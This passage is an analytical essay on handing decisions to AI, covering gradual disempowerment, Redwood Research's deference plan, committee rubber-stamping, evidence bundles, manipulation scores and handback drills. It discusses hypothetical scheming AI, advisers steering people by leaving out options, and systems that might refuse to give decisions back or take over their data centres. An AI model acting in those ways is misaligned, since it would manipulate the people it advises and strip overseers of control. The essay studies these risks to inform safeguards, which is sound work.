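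Niu also has statistical evidence from ten countries between 2016 and 2024. As a country's online government services improved, a public database became less likely to record any AI failure there. With only 80 observations, the main estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and Niu accepts that well-run governments may have fewer failures. The Dutch case is better evidence because it shows formal review failing in a state with an excellent reputation for digital government.

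### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to whole societies. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people. A government funded by taxes on wages has reason to want healthy, educated workers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order. States funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. If AI does most of the work, governments everywhere could end up in a similar position.

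Citizens would still vote and politicians would still pass laws, but the politicians might increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone or seeking power for itself.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to correct a failing one can simply move the problem. For example, if people lose their wages and the state supports them, they come to depend on a state that needs them less than before. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

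*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that the disempowerment of everybody is much less of a worry. People would still own capital and could tax whatever AI earned, so the end of wages would not by itself make humanity poor, though it could leave most of the wealth with a few people. The notes also question why the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would let themselves lose power if truthful, superintelligent assistants could warn them. According to the notes, the convincing versions of the argument either need misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans in control. The notes offer a guess that the disempowerment of all humans despite AI being aligned is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

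David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin that competition can produce a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI is perfectly aligned. A defender of the paper illustrated this online with two rival teams. Each team asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible within a week, but one adds the condition that its humans must stay in charge. If only the stronger team survives, it will probably be the one that didn't add the condition.

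The crux seems to be a critic's question about why only one team should survive. A few governments that deal with each other repeatedly might agree to keep their people in charge, particularly if they could verify compliance. Thousands of competing firms would find this much harder without a government to enforce it. The critics' case is therefore stronger for leaders than for everybody else. But even leaders would have to ask for a warning and act on it, and the notes themselves describe a possible future in which most people prefer AI that plays down long-term risks and treat warnings as attacks on their status.

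Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that such accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse, as if societies would slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, sometimes before the technology arrives. This is a good reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable. But people resist losses they can see, such as the loss of a job, and are less likely to protest when a committee approves good recommendations too readily.

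### Trust too early, decisions too late

The AI Futures Project worries that people will also insist on approving things when their approval does no good. *Types of Handoff to AIs* tentatively predicts that the people in charge of AI programmes will hand over trust too early and decisions too late. A company might give a superhuman system control of its own data centres and permission to improve itself, which would let it take over the world if it chose to. The company might still require a person to approve every useful thing the system did elsewhere. People would then face most of the danger of powerful AI while getting only part of the help. The group accepts that such a period could make sense, because even an honest system may have different aims from the people it serves.

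Leaders might have understandable reasons to trust AI systems early. America and China might not believe each other's promises to respect a treaty forever, but both might trust a suitably designed AI system to enforce it. Any system powerful enough to enforce a treaty on a superpower could also do great harm.

Pointless delay and routine approval can come from the same rule. Suppose a committee works eight hours a day and has to approve every decision an AI system makes. With 20 decisions a day, it can spend 24 minutes on each. With 200, it must either leave 180 waiting or spend less than two and a half minutes on each, enough to read a summary and sign. It would do better to examine the 20 most important decisions and delegate the others within limits. But if the AI system chose the 20, it could leave out the ones the committee would refuse.

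In a comment under Redwood Research's plan for deferring to AI, the plan's author thought it could be right to hand over trust even with a serious chance that the AI systems were scheming, if the alternatives were worse. To hand over decisions safely, people would also need the systems to be wise, and to be genuinely trying, on questions where people cannot check the answers.

### Deferring in a hurry

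Redwood Research wrote its plan mainly for people who are running out of time, perhaps because a rival is close behind. It thinks handing nearly everything to AI is probably the best option in that situation, although it does not argue for this and says buying more time would be much better. It would defer to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, roughly as capable as top human experts, because it expects more capable ones to be harder to align.

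People would still make the long-run decisions about values, including what to do with resources in space. The systems would have to remain "corrigible", meaning they would accept correction from a particular group of people or from an institution that people ultimately run. Redwood's example of an institution is some part of the US government, so "people" could mean a fairly small number of officials.

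The first systems would not need to be perfect. Redwood hopes that systems that start out wise and aligned enough will make their successors wiser and better aligned, which it calls a "Basin of Good Deference". Suppose the first system gives seriously bad advice on 1% of important questions. After ten generations, that rate would fall to about 0.1% if each generation cut it by 20%, but rise to nearly 14% if each generation raised it by 30%.

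Given a good start, Redwood guesses that the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead over other dangers, such as one month. The 90% has a question mark after it in the original, and it leaves out much of the difficulty. The plan mostly assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming, which it describes as a large part of the problem. If they had an 80% chance of avoiding scheming and then a 60% chance of an otherwise good start (both figures are invented), the chance of success by this route would be

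$$0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 \approx 43\%$$

Redwood admits that it does not know how capable or wise the first systems have to be. It is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but is unsure how it works or how hard it is to reach. Developers would have to show that good behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't, and they probably won't know how much lead time the systems need. Redwood also regrets that its post does not give a clear picture of what deference requires. That is a serious weakness in a plan that people might have to follow in a hurry, though admitting it makes the plan easier to improve.

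### Whether people can keep the decisions about values

Reserving some decisions for people is meant to stop important choices from passing to AI by default. In Redwood's plan, this depends on separating questions of value from the factual and strategic work that AI would do. The two can be very hard to separate, as in deciding how to divide space.

Suppose an international convention has to divide 100 star systems between people alive now and later generations. The delegates debate the principle for a year, vote for equal shares, and leave the technical work to an AI. Ten of the systems are close and would each yield 30 units of energy, while the other 90 are far away and would each yield 2. The AI could give each side 50 systems, with all the close ones going to the living because they can use them sooner. The living would then get 380 of the 480 units, or 79%, rather than the half they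 would get if the AI divided the energy equally.

Both divisions follow from the vote, so the choice of unit has settled much of what the delegates thought they were deciding. They could correct this easily if they knew about it. The convention could require the AI to bring back to the delegates any technical choice that would greatly change who gets what, and pay someone with opposing interests, such as a lawyer for later generations, to look for any the AI missed.

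Other questions are harder to divide up. A forecast of the number of digital minds in a thousand years depends on how many minds people decide to create, and whether those minds count as a later generation is a moral question. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, permission for a company to launch the first probes could settle the long-run division before the convention meets. Yet that permission might look like short-term strategy, which Redwood would leave to AI.

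People can therefore safely leave narrow factual questions, such as whether a probe can reach a given star, to a reliable system. They need to see definitions and any forecasts that depend on their own choices. They also need to decide for themselves on any step that would be hard to undo, even if it doesn't look like a decision about values.

### More time and more than one adviser

Slowing down helps when people have too little time to judge what they are approving. A committee with a month to consider a treaty can consult outsiders and ask for other options. The extra time does little for members who no longer know how to assess a treaty, or who expect to agree anyway.

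Delay is also a greater disadvantage when rivals don't wait. Kulveit and colleagues consider rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they warn that the more value people give up by following such rules, the stronger the incentive to get round them. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps unless countries coordinate. Some writers on handoff hope that AI systems, once in charge, would slow things down themselves, because they might be better than people at negotiating and at proving they can be trusted. But people would then get the extra time only after handing over the decisions they needed it for.

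A second adviser helps with a different failure, in which the first one misleads people or leaves out an option. Its agreement with the first is limited evidence, because the two can share errors. But a government that can switch advisers can refuse a recommendation without having to do all the work itself. Having several advisers does less to prevent routine approval, since a committee can just as easily sign whatever most of them recommend. The committee would have more to judge if it saw where the advisers disagreed before it saw any recommendation.

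Oberman's model suggests two further safeguards. The first is a cap on how much of a person's behaviour can follow the advice. This would limit how much more control she could lose, but it would not undo what the adviser had already changed. The officials who enforced a cap across society would also probably be using the same advisers as everyone else. The second is to regularly wipe the adviser's memory and return the user to her earlier level of reliance. If done often enough, this could remove the incentive to build reliance. Wiping the memory alone might not be enough if she still trusted the system as much as before, and it would also remove the knowledge of her circumstances that made the advice useful.

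### Who decides what the advisers are like

Having several advisers also helps less if a few people have shaped them all. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, William MacAskill said he expects people to increasingly hand their decisions to AI over the coming years. On many matters, he said, they won't have strong views and will be happy to let the system guide them. This will give the systems wide discretion, and a handful of companies currently determine how they use it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that only a few people inside each company have primary responsibility for a model's personality, and MacAskill agreed.

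Suppose 100 million people ask an AI system about something they have no firm opinion on, and a change in its training alters what 2% of them decide. The company has changed two million decisions, although each conversation looks like ordinary advice. MacAskill worries about many modest effects like this, and about rare cases with very high stakes, such as how a system behaves in a constitutional crisis or when somebody asks it to align its successor.

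Wiblin suggested that many people would be disturbed if a system weighed their request against its own agenda for improving them, especially if its designers had very different values from theirs. MacAskill answered that AI should be neither purely obedient nor free to pursue whatever aims it has. For example, an AI could help someone with an ethical dilemma do whatever she wants at that moment, or help her think about what she values. He prefers the second, as long as the system doesn't promote a particular moral theory.

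There is also a safety argument for obedience. A system with no aims of its own has less reason to seek power, and if it started manipulating people, developers would know that something had gone wrong. MacAskill takes this argument seriously but thinks a system without aims might pick up bad aims during training. He thinks experiments should settle the question.

Companies could publish the character they want their models to have and let outsiders test whether the models have it. Users could then choose advisers knowing something about their dispositions. But a few employees would still write the options, and people who depend on one system at work may have no choice. It would be more democratic to let the public help decide how systems should behave in the rare, dangerous cases, where a user cannot simply try another product.

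### Records of influence

An adviser can shape a decision through what it gives a person to read, and records can help reveal this. Niu wants AI systems that prepare important documents to keep an "evidence bundle" that separately lists the sources the system used, the sources it found but rejected, and the passages it cut for lack of space. A reviewer could notice, for example, that objections from trade unions never reach the minister. The bundle would still leave out anything the system never found, such as the former employees' private letters in the minister's case.

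A writer on handoff imagines a more ambitious record. An AI system asks someone to choose between two options, then suggests that he would want to read a certain essay first. He asks how reading it would change his "manipulation factor", an imaginary official score. The system says the score would rise from 14.61 to 14.63, against a limit of 50. It adds that one person wrote the essay in 12 hours in November 2029, and that by then AI systems had done 470,620 human-years of thinking about human minds that could have influenced the essay. They had spent 261 hours thinking about his mind in particular. The system also had to pick from a fixed list of 10 million essays, which limited how precisely it could tailor the choice to him.

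Nobody knows how to calculate such a score, but it is useful to treat influence as something that builds up. If every essay added 0.02, he would reach the limit after about 1,770 essays, or in less than a year at five a day. The fixed list is a weaker protection than it seems. Choosing one essay from 10 million takes about 23 yes-or-no choices, but if the list contains one good essay for each option, a single choice between them might decide the matter. An auditor would also want to know which essays the system could have suggested but didn't.

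### Practice and handback

The same writer thinks AI systems might return decisions to people after a handoff, and calls this handback. The AIs might conclude that the handoff was a mistake, finish a limited job such as ending an arms race, or be unable to go further without becoming too capable to trust. They might even discover that they were misaligned and be honest enough to stop. The writer thinks handback is likely enough that people should keep their decision-making institutions in the meantime.

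A reader replied that keeping the institutions would probably not be enough, because the institutions could lose the competence to take over again. After a handoff, people might mostly answer the systems' questions and review their proposals. That would give them practice at judging solutions, but not at coming up with options, choosing under pressure and carrying out the choice. The reader argued that people can judge difficult work because they have done similar work. Their reviews might sound competent long after they had lost the ability to produce anything comparable, and if the handoff went well, the problem would get worse because nothing would expose the loss.

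This may be slightly overstated, since people can often recognise good work that they could not have produced. But a reviewer who sees only an adviser's proposals will have trouble noticing that a better one is missing, and advisers often settle decisions by leaving options out. Oberman's cap and memory resets would not help, because neither addresses the skills people lose through disuse.

Regular practice could help. A ministry might have a small team prepare its own plan for one decision in ten before it sees the AI's. The ministry could still follow the AI's plan when it was better, so the exercise would take staff time without making the decisions worse. Comparing the two plans would show whether the team was falling behind, and sometimes whether the AI had missed something. Airline pilots still practise in simulators for emergencies that most of them will never face, even though flying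 has a good safety record.

Even well-practised officials could not take over a system that only AI understands. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI might write laws too complex for people to follow, and they suggest requiring AI's work in law and other institutions to be understandable. A government that wants people to be able to take back control would have to keep some of its rules simpler than an AI system would choose, and accept that they might work less well.

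A government could test whether it can take decisions back from AI systems by running a drill. For two weeks a year, a department would work without AI while an outside team recorded which decisions it could still make, how long they took, and which it had to postpone. The government would also have to specify in advance who could call for a real handback and who would then make the decisions. If only the AI systems could start a handback, or if the decisions went to the officials who worked most closely with them, most citizens would gain little from it.

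Drills and practice prepare people to take decisions back from AI systems that cooperate. If the systems refused, trained officials and readable laws would not be enough to force a handback. Handback is a good safeguard against an honest mistake, or against a temporary arrangement that becomes permanent because nobody is ready to end it. People would have to guard against a system that would try to stay in charge before they put it in a position to refuse.
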